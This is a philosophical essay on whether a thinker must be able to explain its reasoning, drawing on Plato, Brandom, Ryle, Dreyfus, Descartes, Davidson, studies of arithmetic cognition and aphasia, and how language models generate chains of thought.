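# Must a thinker be able to explain its reasoning? Philosophical criteria for thought, in people and in machines

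## What it means to think and to explain one's reasoning

Thinking is a mental activity that includes judging, drawing conclusions, solving problems and deliberating about what to do. Philosophers disagree about what makes an activity thinking, and so about who or what does it. One proposal, the explanation criterion, is that a system (a person, animal or machine) thinks only if it can give a coherent step-by-step account of its reasoning. Most adults meet this criterion at least some of the time, while infants and animals seem to fail it. Computer programs that answer questions in fluent prose are harder to classify, because they give step-by-step accounts on request but people disagree about the value of those accounts.

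For any particular system, the criterion leads to a short argument:

(1) A system thinks only if it reaches conclusions for reasons.

(2) It does so only if it can state those reasons in order.

(3) This system cannot.

(4) So it does not think.

The argument is valid, meaning that (4) must be true if the three premises are. Anyone who rejects (4) has to find a false premise or a word that changes meaning between lines. The words most likely to do so are "reasons" and "cannot".

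Premise (1) is a claim about what thinking is. *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* (Stoljar and Zhang, 2024) defends the stronger claim that thinkers are by their nature rational. It argues that ChatGPT would not be rational if it did think, and that it therefore does not think. Premise (1) is weaker, since a bad reason is still a reason. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) makes this point against Stoljar and Zhang with the example of a mathematics teacher marking homework, who does not conclude from an incorrect inference that the pupil made no inference at all.

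The argument depends mostly on premise (2), which combines the ideas that a thinker has access to its own reasons and that it can put them into words in the right order. Neither idea obviously follows from having reasons. Premises (1) and (2) together yield the explanation criterion. Premise (3) is a factual claim about one system, which observation might confirm or refute.

The criterion says that anything unable to explain its reasoning does not think, which makes the ability to explain a necessary condition for thinking. It does not say that the ability is sufficient, or guarantees thinking, so the argument cannot show that a machine thinks, however well the machine explains itself. An answer book contains step-by-step solutions and does not think. The ability to explain might also be neither necessary nor sufficient and still be good evidence of thinking. A teacher asks pupils to show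 their working because a pupil who can do so probably did not copy, but the same teacher can accept that a quiet pupil worked the answer out and cannot say how. The classroom example supports the claim that explanations are how we usually tell whether someone is thinking, but (2) needs the stronger claim that there is no thinking without the ability to explain.

### Thinking and its neighbours

Thinking, as Gottlieb and colleagues use the word, involves moving between thoughts, so merely having a thought is not enough. Someone might believe all morning that it rained last night without that belief leading to another thought. If they conclude from it that the ground is wet, they have made an inference, which means they have accepted a new claim on the basis of claims they already accepted. If the rain instead reminds them of a wet childhood holiday, that is association, in which one idea brings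 up another without supporting it. Gottlieb and colleagues count association as thinking too, and they leave open the possibility of minds that can think only by association. If such minds are possible, (1) is false.

Intelligence is a separate and vaguer concept. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) points out that it has no agreed definition and cites a survey that discusses more than 70. Most of them concern how well a system performs. But success at a task doesn't show how the system succeeded or which part of it was responsible. This is also true of the conversational test with which Alan Turing replaced the question "can machines think?" in 1950. In human sight, for example, the eye receives an ambiguous pattern of light and early vision has to infer what is out there, yet nobody supposes that the person is performing inferences. Philosophers call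 a process person-level when the thinker as a whole carries it out, rather than a part such as early vision. The four-line argument concerns person-level reasoning, so showing that a task requires inference is not enough to show that the machine as a whole infers.

Understanding and having the right answer do not always go together. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (Dowker, 2023), a review of research on arithmetic, describes a patient with brain damage who could not judge roughly how large a number was but could still do some exact sums by rote. Another patient, after a stroke, recalled number facts badly but reasoned about numbers and estimated as well as healthy people did. The split also occurs without an injury. Dowker tested 80 four-year-olds on whether they could count objects and whether they understood that counting tells you how many there are. Of the proficient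 counters, 22 per cent failed the second task because they grabbed some objects instead of counting them out.

Many people reserve the word "thinking" for episodes they are aware of, but Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be wholly nonconscious. If it can, a thinker may have reasons that it cannot report, which makes (2) hard to defend. A defender of (2) does better with the narrower usage, but must then deny that anything we do unawares is thinking.

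### Justifying an answer and reporting how one got it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an action, reasons that motivate it, and reasons that explain it. Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. There may be a good reason to do so, because the tax will reduce obesity in children, but the government's own reason may be that some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Othello's case shows that motivating and explanatory reasons can differ too. He kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, while the fact that he believes in it explains his act. The entry deals with actions, but an earlier one, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009), also distinguishes justifying from explaining for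 attitudes, which include beliefs.

Premise (1) concerns the reasons that lead a thinker to a conclusion, and the argument works only if premise (2) concerns the same reasons. A system does not meet the condition in (2) if the reasons it can give for its conclusion, however good, played no part in reaching it.

Suppose someone asks how you know that 7 × 8 is 56, and you answer, "7 × 7 is 49, and 7 more is 56." This is a justification, a statement of why the conclusion follows, whether or not you reached it that way. A process report is a statement of what actually produced the conclusion. If you recalled 56 from a table learned at school, the accurate process report would be "I remembered it", which gives a listener some reason to trust you but doesn't explain why the answer is 56 and not 54.

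Now suppose you had forgotten this entry in the table and did start from 49. The same sentence would then be both a justification and a process report. The 49 would also be a working step, an intermediate result that the reasoning itself uses, like a carried digit written on paper, because you would have to hold it in mind to add 7. Psychologists make the same distinction between methods. According to *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, a person who works out 5 + 7 through 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12 has to store an interim result, whereas recall takes a single step and requires no such storage.

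In *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems*, LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues (1996) asked undergraduates how they had solved such problems. The students reported recalling the answer directly on about 80 per cent of trials. On the rest they reported other methods, including repeated addition and building on a neighbouring fact, as in getting 6 × 7 from 6 × 6 plus 6. So when a person explains step by step why 7 × 8 is 56, the explanation sometimes describes how they got the answer. If the students' reports are right, it is more often something they would compose afterwards, and a listener cannot tell which from the explanation alone.

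### Why a system might be unable to explain

Premise (3) is the claim that some system "cannot" state its reasons, and the obstacle may lie in quite different places.

A system may have no language. Gottlieb and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Cameron Buckner. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, because giraffes kick, but some lions have learned to attack when a giraffe is stuck in a sandy riverbed. No lion can say that the sand was its reason, but we can conclude that the sand was not its reason only if we already accept (2). Dowker mentions a similar human case, a patient with Broca's aphasia, a speech disorder that follows brain damage. The patient recalled number facts very poorly but was excellent at deriving one sum from another. Broca's aphasia impairs language without abolishing it, so the case shows only that skill in stepwise working need not decline along with speech.

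A system may instead have language but no access to its own process. Simple addition may be an example in people. Most psychologists hold that adults recall the answer to a sum like 3 + 2, but Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue that adults count so fast that they do not notice. Their evidence is that adults take very slightly longer as the total grows, even when both numbers are four or less. Chen and Campbell disagree, and attribute the delay to interference between stored facts.

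In *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to study how 128 children, adolescents and adults add. In eight- and nine-year-olds, many of whom still count, activity in three brain regions rose with the size of the sum. In older participants, the same regions still responded to size when both numbers were four or less, but not reliably when one of them was five or more. The researchers took this as a sign that counting had become automatic. The support is moderate because, among adults, the two kinds of problem differed significantly in only one of the three regions, and activity in a region is weak evidence about which process is happening there.

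Both camps accept the point that matters for premise (3), which is that recall and automatic counting would each be too quick to reach consciousness. Asking people therefore cannot show which process they use. Introspection, which is learning about one's own mental states by a route that outsiders lack, does not help here. An adult who says "I just remembered that 3 + 2 is 5" may be sincere but wrong about how they got the answer. The counting hypothesis covers only very small additions and casts no doubt on recall of 7 × 8. If it is right, though, people doing these small additions go through ordered steps that they cannot state.

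Sometimes there are no steps to state. Someone who simply recalls 56 reaches the answer without any intermediate result, so they have not hidden or forgotten any steps. One might fairly reply that recall is not reasoning, and that the reasoning took place years ago when the child learned the table. But this moves the dispute from (2), what a thinker must be able to say, to (1), which mental events count as thinking. Artificial neural networks raise a further difficulty, because an engineer could in principle list, in order, every multiplication that led to a given output without any of those steps looking like a reason.

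### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and solve problems. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the same network again. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) writes the network as a function κ_θ(· | x), where x is the context, θ stands for the numbers set by training, and the output is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Training adjusts θ so that the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text receive high probability. The probabilities depend on which tokens are in the context, not on who supplied them. If "sat" is the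 most likely token after "The cat", and the program always picks the most likely token, then "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same finished text. A chain of thought is text that the model produces before its answer. This text becomes part of the context, so it can affect what follows. For example, once the model has written "7 × 7 is 49", the probabilities for the next tokens change. A chain of thought can therefore contain steps that the model uses to reach its answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it is also faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the answer.

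Engineers call running a trained model "inference", which can cause confusion. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) accepts that choosing the word that best continues a text is an inference, but a purely statistical one. A model often produces "fire" after "smoke" because the two words occur together in its training data. A person who sees smoke and concludes that there is a fire relies on a belief about what causes smoke. Philosophers dispute whether the model's step is ever an inference in that ordinary sense. Højer would like researchers to replace "reasoning" with "inference", which in statistics means generalising from sample data and has no psychological overtones. The word does have those overtones in philosophy, so the change would help only among statisticians.

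### What a product label can settle

Several companies describe their models as "reasoning" models, and some models have a setting named "thinking" that a user can switch on. LaCroix and colleagues explain why these labels are not expert testimony that the models reason or think. They use the term strategic polysemy for cases in which a word has several related meanings and a speaker gains by keeping more than one available. They call the variety they find in AI "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A familiar word is redefined in a narrow technical sense but still calls up its everyday meaning, and its users can fall back on the technical sense when someone objects. Incentives and mixed audiences are enough to produce this, even if nobody intends to deceive.

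*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, made chains of thought popular. It defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning. This use of the word "reasoning" spread to the technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, where better "reasoning" meant better scores on standard tests. The "thinking" switch in some recent models makes their responses longer and more elaborate.

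In its technical sense, the label is true but describes only the form of the output, since it means that the model writes more before it answers. Using the label in its everyday sense asserts what is in dispute without evidence. Neither use is evidence of whether the system reaches conclusions for reasons. The same caution applies to the critics. A word can be good for sales and still be accurate, and a model might think even though its makers had poor grounds for saying so. LaCroix and colleagues add that such words lead the public to credit AI systems with capacities beyond those they implement. This is a claim about the systems themselves, so an analysis of vocabulary cannot establish it.

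## Whether a thinker must be able to give reasons

The idea that people who cannot explain what they do lack something important is at least as old as Plato. In the *Gorgias* (translated by Lamb, 1925), Socrates says that cookery is only a knack, not a craft, because cooks can give no account of the real nature of the things they use and so cannot state the cause of any of them. He later adds that doctors have studied both the patient's nature and the reason for the treatment and can give an account of each, while cooks rely on routine and their memory of what usually results.

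Socrates expects the doctor to justify the treatment with an account of the patient and the treatment, rather than report what went through his own mind. A doctor who truthfully said "I tried what worked last time" would be reporting his process, but he would sound exactly like the cook. Plato's standard for a complete justification is also so high that few working doctors could have met it. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Plato's Conception of Knowledge*, argues that for Plato a fully adequate explanation must refer to the Form of the Good and so must explain things by their purpose.

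### What Plato's poets lack

In Plato's *Apology* (translated by Fowler, 1914), Socrates describes searching Athens for someone wiser than himself. He asked poets to explain the poems they seemed to have worked on most carefully, and he says almost anyone present could have explained them better than the poets did. He concluded that poets compose by nature and inspiration, as prophets do, and know none of the things they say. The craftsmen he questioned next did know many fine things, but their skill misled them into thinking they were wise about everything else.

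Socrates is denying that the poets have knowledge. It is less clear whether he is also denying that they think, and most of what Plato wrote on the subject suggests that he is not. In Plato's *Symposium*, someone who judges correctly but cannot give a reason is between wisdom and ignorance. Plato's *Meno* (translated by Lamb, 1924) has the best-known example, a man who has never been to the town of Larisa but has a correct opinion about which road leads there. He "thinks the truth instead of knowing it", and anyone who follows him will arrive. But he may not keep that opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. "Causal reasoning" ties an opinion down and turns it into knowledge. A guide who knows why the road leads to Larisa is less likely to change his mind when a stranger contradicts him, which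 is a good practical reason to want explanations from people. But a guide who cannot explain why the road leads there still has an opinion about it.

Plato comes closest to the explanation criterion when he writes about inspiration. In the *Meno*, Socrates calls successful statesmen divine, like soothsayers and poets, because they achieve great things while "having no understanding". If a god supplies the words, perhaps the poet does no thinking. Yet Socrates also says that good opinion guides these statesmen, and in Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Fowler, 1921) he defines an opinion as the decision the soul reaches after a silent conversation with itself, asking and answering questions, affirming and denying. Together the two passages imply that a statesman with an opinion has thought about something, but this is only suggestive because they come from different dialogues.

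Socrates' description of thinking as a silent conversation with oneself also gives some support to premise (2) of the four-line argument, that a system reaches conclusions for reasons only if it can state those reasons in order. If thinking is talking to oneself, a thinker should be able to repeat the talk aloud. But Socrates warns that he does not know his description to be true, and he allows that the decision may come "with a sudden bound", which would leave little to repeat. People also forget conversations, so a thinker might be unable to repeat one that did take place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the *Theaetetus*, the last definition of knowledge that the dialogue examines is true judgment with an "account". Even on that definition, the account is added to the judgment, so a person can judge without having one.

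### From knowledge to thought

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this tradition its modern slogan, "the logical space of reasons", in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). A thermometer can register that a room is at 20 degrees, but it does not know this. Sellars argued that when we say a person knows it, we describe the person's state and also place it in the space of reasons, where people justify what they say and are able to justify it. Like Plato, Sellars was writing about knowledge. McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, connects this remark about the space of reasons with what Sellars elsewhere calls epistemic facts.

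Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, extended the idea from knowing to judging, a step that Plato did not take and that the explanation criterion needs. Brandom takes from Kant the idea that we are responsible for our judgments. If you judge that a bridge is safe, you commit yourself to that claim, and other people may ask what entitles you to it. They may ask this whether the judgment is true or false, so the demand for reasons doesn't depend on whether you have knowledge.

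Brandom's best-known illustration is a parrot. Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and the bird never makes a mistake. It sorts objects by colour as well as a person does, and yet it seems to have no idea what it is saying. Brandom's view of what is missing comes to an argument with four premises:

(a) Responding reliably to red things is not enough for having the concept of red.

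To have the concept of red, a thinker must also understand what follows from a thing's being red, what that rules out, and what would support the claim that it is red.

(c) Only someone who can give reasons and ask for them has that grasp.

(d) Thinking requires concepts.

If all four are true, only those who can give and ask for reasons can think.

Few philosophers would say that the parrot has our concept of red, but some would grant it more than Brandom does. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor tried to explain how a mental state can be about something by appealing to its causal connections to that thing, without relying on inference. On such a theory the parrot might have at least a crude representation of red. Brandom replies that reliability alone does not determine what the bird is responding to, because a red object, the light it reflects and the activity in the bird's eye all come before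 the squawk. A human speaker who says "red" draws conclusions about the object and none about their own retina, which shows that the word is about the object. Causal theorists have other ways of picking out the right cause, but none is generally accepted.

Premise (b) raises the question of how many inferences a person has to grasp to have a concept. Someone who has never heard that scarlet is a shade of red still has the concept of red, and so does a small child who knows only that red things are coloured and are not green. Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this kind of objection to theories like Brandom's. If every inference matters to a word's meaning, no two people mean quite the same thing by it, and if only some matter, defenders of the theory have to say which. Brandom accepts that nobody masters all the inferences. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes grasping a concept a matter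 of degree, which makes it hard to see why thinking should be all or nothing.

Premise (c), which ties the grasp of a concept to conversation, is the weakest of the four. A wild bird that has learned that red berries are ripe eats them and passes over the green ones. It acts on what redness implies and excludes, though nobody can ask it for its reasons. *Brandom and the brutes* argues that inferentialism, the theory that concepts get their content from inferences, has no good reason to restrict itself to language users, and that Brandom keeps the restriction despite considerable evidence against it. Brandom would answer that the wild bird just has more habits than the parrot. On his view, grasping that red excludes green means treating anyone who calls the same patch both colours as mistaken, and only creatures that hold each other to what they have said can do this. This answer explains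 how conversation adds the ability to criticise, but not why a creature without that ability should have no grasp of implication at all.

Brandom distinguishes sapience, which is conceptual understanding, from sentience, and this limits what premise (d) can show. *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta 2026) explains that sentience in this sense includes animals' flexible, purposive navigation of their surroundings. Many people would call some of that thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues also use the word more widely than Brandom does, since they count association as thinking. So even if the whole argument works, it shows only that one important kind of thinking requires reasons, and leaves open whether there are other kinds.

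### What Brandom's test asks for

Brandom does not expect a thinker to know any formal logic. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains that he starts from material inference, which reflects the inferences people actually make and the norms of their community, and treats formal logic as derived from it. "This is red, so it is coloured" is a good inference as it stands. Someone who can draw it, and who objects when another person calls a patch both red and green all over, is already reasoning in Brandom's sense.

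Brandom does not expect people to defend everything they say. *Making It Explicit* (1994) describes a practice in which many claims stand until someone has grounds to challenge them. He also discusses chicken sexers, workers who sort newly hatched chicks into male and female very reliably and may be unable to say how. Brandom accepts that such a person can know that a chick is male without being able to offer a reason, but he denies that everybody could be like this all the time. In his view, someone has to be able to treat the sorter's reliability as a reason for believing the verdict, because otherwise the sorting would be only a habit and there would be no verdict to believe.

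Brandom requires a general mastery of justification, which people acquire and exercise with others. As the chicken sexers show, he does not require people to report how they reached a particular conclusion. Someone who justifies 7 × 8 = 56 by starting from 7 × 7 meets his standard even if they recalled the answer from school. Experiments suggest that people often misdescribe how they reached a conclusion, but this does not show that they fail Brandom's standard.

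Premise (2) of the four-line argument is about the reasons that led the thinker to the conclusion. Brandom's argument supports a different claim, that a system thinks only if it can take part in justifying and challenging claims. Anyone who uses his argument against a machine must therefore replace premise (3) with the claim that the machine cannot do this, and support that claim. Evidence that the machine misreports its own processing would not be enough.

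### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked the view that an action is intelligent because of theorising that comes before it. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, you must first consult a rule for doing it. A cook who salts a soup intelligently must then first consult a rule about salt. But people can consult rules intelligently or stupidly. The cook might pick a rule meant for bread, or apply the right rule to the wrong pot. So to consult the rule about salt intelligently, the cook must first consult another rule, about choosing rules, and consulting that one intelligently requires a third. This series has no end, so the cook would never start salting the soup. Since people do cook intelligently, they must be able to do some things intelligently without consulting a rule first. Lewis Carroll had published a similar regress about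 inference in 1895.

This is a strong argument against the view Ryle attacked, but the explanation criterion is different. It requires a thinker to be *able* to state its reasons, possibly afterwards and only if someone asks. A cook can salt the soup without a word and then explain why it needed salt.

Ryle's regress argument can be adapted to the criterion that a thinker must be able to explain its reasoning. Giving a coherent explanation is surely thinking, so the cook must be able to explain the explanation, and then to explain that. This regress is less damaging than Ryle's, because the cook only has to be able to continue it, not finish it before starting. Still, real people run out of answers after three or four rounds of "why?", and nobody concludes that they were not thinking. A defender of the criterion therefore has to limit how much a thinker must be able to explain. Brandom's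 practice of giving and asking for reasons has such a limit, since claims can stand unchallenged.

Brandom also uses a regress argument, which Sambrotta describes as an objection to "regulism", the view that following a rule means formulating and consulting it at every step. As Wittgenstein pointed out, a stated rule needs interpreting, and if the interpretation is another stated rule, that needs interpreting too. Brandom concludes that explicit rules rest on a practice in which people treat moves as correct or incorrect without first saying why, and his defence of reason-giving, the most developed one, starts from that practical ability.

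Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's first step, arguing in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts, and that people can use such knowledge without stopping to think about it. In an example they borrowed from Carl Ginet, you leave a room by turning the doorknob and pushing, which shows you know this will open the door, even if you never put that into words in your mind. The example fits the explanation criterion quite well, because you could easily say what you knew if someone asked. A person who acted just as skilfully but couldn't say what they knew would be a harder case.

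### Experts who cannot state their rules

Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts are such people. He and his brother Stuart described five stages in which adults acquire a skill, from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified. A competent driver weighs up the situation and chooses a plan. An expert just sees what to do and does it. Dreyfus compared the beginner's rules to the training wheels on a child's bicycle. Nobody supposes that the wheels, once removed, are still invisibly holding the bicycle up, and he saw no better reason to suppose that the rules keep working unconsciously. His view differs from Thevenot and Barrouillet's hypothesis that people count without noticing.

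Dreyfus also saw himself as answering Plato. In the *Meno*, the "causal reasoning" that ties down opinions is a kind of recollection, because Plato held that the soul once knew the principles and has forgotten them, and that a philosopher who asks the right questions can bring them back. Dreyfus answered that an expert who fails to state a rule has usually not forgotten anything. If a questioner insists, the expert falls back on the rules that beginners learn, and a machine that follows those rules performs like a beginner. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, notes that Dreyfus argued more broadly, over several decades, that AI research mistook intelligence for rule-following or pattern recognition cut off from a life in the world.

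Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had the international master Julio Kaplan add up numbers that he heard at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. This is good evidence that a strong player can find strong moves without analysing them in words at the time, although it comes from only one player, at a speed that leaves little time for analysis anyway. The test also leaves open whether Kaplan could have justified his moves afterwards, as chess masters routinely do when they annotate their games.

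In defense of reason-giving, John McDowell replied to Hubert Dreyfus in 2007 that a person can act for a reason without stepping back to reflect on it, and that the ability to give reasons may be at work even in action that feels entirely absorbed. Barbara Montero went further in *Thought in Action* (2016), arguing that experts often think consciously about what they are doing and perform better as a result. Neither argument requires experts to explain their reasoning in detail. If a chess player says only "the knight belonged there", McDowell can count that as a reason, even though it is not a step-by-step account.

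A defender of the criterion could also accept what Dreyfus says about experts and deny that their best moves involve thinking. Dreyfus would not have objected, since he and his brother called expert performance "arational" and kept "rational" for the merely competent. But this view implies that a grandmaster who sees the winning move at once has not been thinking, while a beginner who reasons step by step to a move that loses his queen has. Most people would rather give up the criterion than accept that.

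### Brandom's test and language models

A language model that processes only text is almost the reverse of the parrot. It has never responded to a red thing, but it can state that scarlet things are red and that red things are not green all over. Brandom rejects "hyper-inferentialism", the view that inferences between sentences are all there is to meaning, in favour of a "strong" version that also includes links to perception and action. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* suggests that models which handle images as well as text could fit the strong version. If so, the missing link to perception is an engineering problem, and the remaining question is whether a model can play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

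Marchettoni (2025) argues that if an AI system can play this game, it has a place in the space of reasons, and that a neural network could be a rational agent despite being extremely complex. This fits Brandom's account, because complexity makes it hard to report the process that produced an answer, whereas the game requires players to justify their answers. Similarly, no one can trace what happens in a human judge's brain, but people still argue with judges about the law. Marchettoni's claim is conditional, however, so someone still has to show that a particular system can play the game.

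Sambrotta argues that current models simulate assertion and do not commit themselves to anything. He grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but he distinguishes following a rule from behaving in a way that happens to match it. Children learn to follow the rules of language from people who correct them and hold them answerable for what they say. Engineers train a model to assign high probability to likely sequences of words, and Sambrotta holds that what it learns remains statistical even after further training on human feedback. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes a related objection about a model that generates several explanations and selects the most frequent one. It argues that the selection is statistical and that the model does not endorse that explanation as its own conclusion.

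But how a system learned does not settle what it has learned. A neuroscientist could describe a child's language learning entirely as changing connections between cells, without mentioning commitments. Sambrotta would answer that commitments are not found in anyone's machinery because they belong to the practice. If so, the model's statistical training cannot be what disqualifies it.

One could instead look at how a model behaves when someone challenges it. By Brandom's standard, a speaker who runs into an inconsistency loses the entitlement to a claim and has to repair it or take it back. Researchers can test whether a model does this consistently. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* examines a short answer from the model Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, but one answer from one model is far too little to go on.

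Fenoglio rejects all tests of this kind. He argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and that no behavioural evidence can show that a system occupies such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines one. If he is right, a more capable model would be no closer to making a commitment. But even a perfect justification from a model would not change Fenoglio's verdict or Sambrotta's, so neither of them supports premise (3), that the system is unable to state its reasons.

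Treating thought as a matter of position also raises a difficulty. In the *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy, who has almost no legal standing, how to double the area of a square. The boy gets it wrong twice, sees why, and reaches the answer with a good deal of prompting. He was obviously thinking. Fenoglio might say that Socrates gave the boy a position for the length of the conversation by challenging his answers and expecting him to correct them. But people treat language models the same way every day. If the boy was thinking and the model is not, the difference must be something about the boy himself, such as his understanding of the objection or his ability to suffer for a mistake. Those facts about him would hold even if nobody had asked him anything.

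## Whether thought requires language

A being without language cannot explain its reasoning verbally, so if even one such being thinks, the explanation criterion is false as it stands. René Descartes and Donald Davidson both denied that animals think, partly because animals lack speech, and a defender of the criterion might look to them for support. The evidence that thought does not require language comes from adults who have lost most of their language, infants who have barely begun to acquire it, and apes.

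### Descartes's test

In part V of his *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like human beings and asked how anyone could tell the difference. His main test was conversation. He could picture a machine that asked what you wanted if you pressed one spot and cried out in pain if you pressed another. But he thought no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He added that such machines might do some things better than we do but would fail at others. He thought a mechanism needs a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, while reason is a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation.

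Descartes held that animals fail the same test. He rejected the objection that they merely lack the organs for speech, because magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot converse, while deaf people who have never spoken invent signs to make themselves understood. He concluded that animals have no reason at all. He was more cautious in a 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More. He still called speech the only certain sign of thought, but he admitted that nobody could prove that animals have no thoughts, because the human mind does not reach into their hearts.

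Descartes's test is easier to pass than the explanation criterion, since it requires sensible replies but no explanation of how one arrived at them. He also treated speech as evidence of reason, which leaves open the possibility of reason without speech. To conclude that animals lack reason because they don't speak, he had to assume that any creature with reason would find some way to express it in language. The deaf people who invented signs support that assumption, but people who reason well after a brain injury has destroyed their grammar count against it. Language models have made the inference from conversation to reason doubtful too. They reply sensibly to a huge range of remarks, so either they have reason or a mechanism without reason can do what Descartes thought required it.

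### Davidson's argument

Davidson, an American philosopher, went further. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that a creature without language has no thoughts to express. His argument has four premises:

(i) A creature that thinks has beliefs.

(ii) A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.

(iii) Having the concept of belief requires grasping the difference between true and false belief.

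(iv) Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp that difference.

If all four are true, no creature without language thinks. Davidson required only that a thinker be able to understand someone else's speech. He did not claim that people always think in words, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it. His argument would therefore rule out thinkers without language as counterexamples to the explanation criterion, but it would not establish the criterion, because someone could understand every word of a conversation and still be unable to explain how they reach their own conclusions.

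Davidson supported premise (i) by pointing out that other kinds of thought depend on beliefs. To wonder whether a gun is loaded, you have to believe a good deal about guns. He doubted that a dog has beliefs of this kind. In an example he took from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. But the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog believes the cat is in the oldest tree. Nothing the dog does seems to settle this. One can object that the example shows only that our words fit the dog's belief badly, and Davidson accepted that it did not prove his case. Another objection is that some thinking, such as association, might not involve beliefs.

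Davidson used surprise to support premise (ii), that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you turn the pocket out and find nothing. You are surprised, and he argued that surprise involves noticing a contrast between what you believed before and what you believe now, which is a belief about a belief.

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, gives a reason to doubt this. A chimpanzee that guesses there is food in a particular cup, and then sees that the cup is empty, can replace its guess with a better one without thinking that the guess was wrong. It only has to think about food and cups. Small children are also a problem for premise (ii). Many three-year-olds fail tests that ask them to predict where a person with a false belief will look for something, yet few people doubt that three-year-olds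 have beliefs. Davidson later said that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between having no mind and having thoughts like an adult's. That may be true, but it makes the boundary he drew look more like a decision about how to use the word "belief" than a discovery about children.

Another common objection to Davidson is that we explain and predict animals' behaviour very successfully by crediting them with beliefs. He replied that someone who did not know how a heat-seeking missile works could explain its behaviour by saying that it wants to destroy the aeroplane. This shows that a useful description can be false, but leaves open whether chimpanzees have beliefs.

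Few people would reject premise (iii) outright, because it is hard to see how anyone could have the concept of belief without the idea that beliefs can be mistaken. The dispute is over how much a creature has to grasp to have that idea. If it needs a general idea of objective truth, perhaps only speakers have one. If it only has to expect a companion to look in the wrong place, premise (iii) is easier to accept, but premise (iv), that this takes language, is no longer obvious.

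Davidson's case for premise (iv) starts from two people who respond to the same object and to each other. When their responses differ, each can form the idea that the object is a certain way regardless of what either of them thinks. He compared a solitary creature to someone bolted to the ground, who cannot judge how far away things are because they have only one viewpoint. But two wolves hunting the same deer also have two viewpoints, and they do not talk. Davidson admitted that he could not prove speech was the only way to acquire the idea of objective truth, and said only that he could think of no other. That is a weak basis for denying that any animal has thoughts.

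### Arithmetic without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia (loss of language) from large injuries to the left side of the brain. In one test, the men had to match a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, one showing the man killing the lion and the other showing the lion killing the man. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers out of 100, and with spoken sentences the men scored 49, 32 and 38.

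Order also matters in subtraction, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. The men scored 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 on subtractions of this kind. On 64 problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), they scored 45, 52 and 43. Someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6, but very few of the men's mistakes came from doing this. However, S.O., a former professor with advanced training in mathematics, solved only 11 of 20 ordinary divisions.

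Silently talking themselves through the sums would have been a poor way for the men to calculate so accurately. S.O. found the right written word for a quantity only 14 per cent of the time, although he always found the right digit, and S.A. had trouble with spoken number words. The men still had some language. Each could match most single words to pictures, but had lost almost all grammar.

These men are strong counterexamples to the claim that a thinker must be able to explain its reasoning in sentences. They were plainly thinking when they solved the bracket problems, but they could not have described their reasoning in words. However, Varley and colleagues let them write down intermediate results in digits, and a reader could follow a calculation from such notes. A defender of the criterion might therefore count written calculation as a step-by-step account. The men would then no longer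 be counterexamples, but the defender would have to accept that an account need not be verbal.

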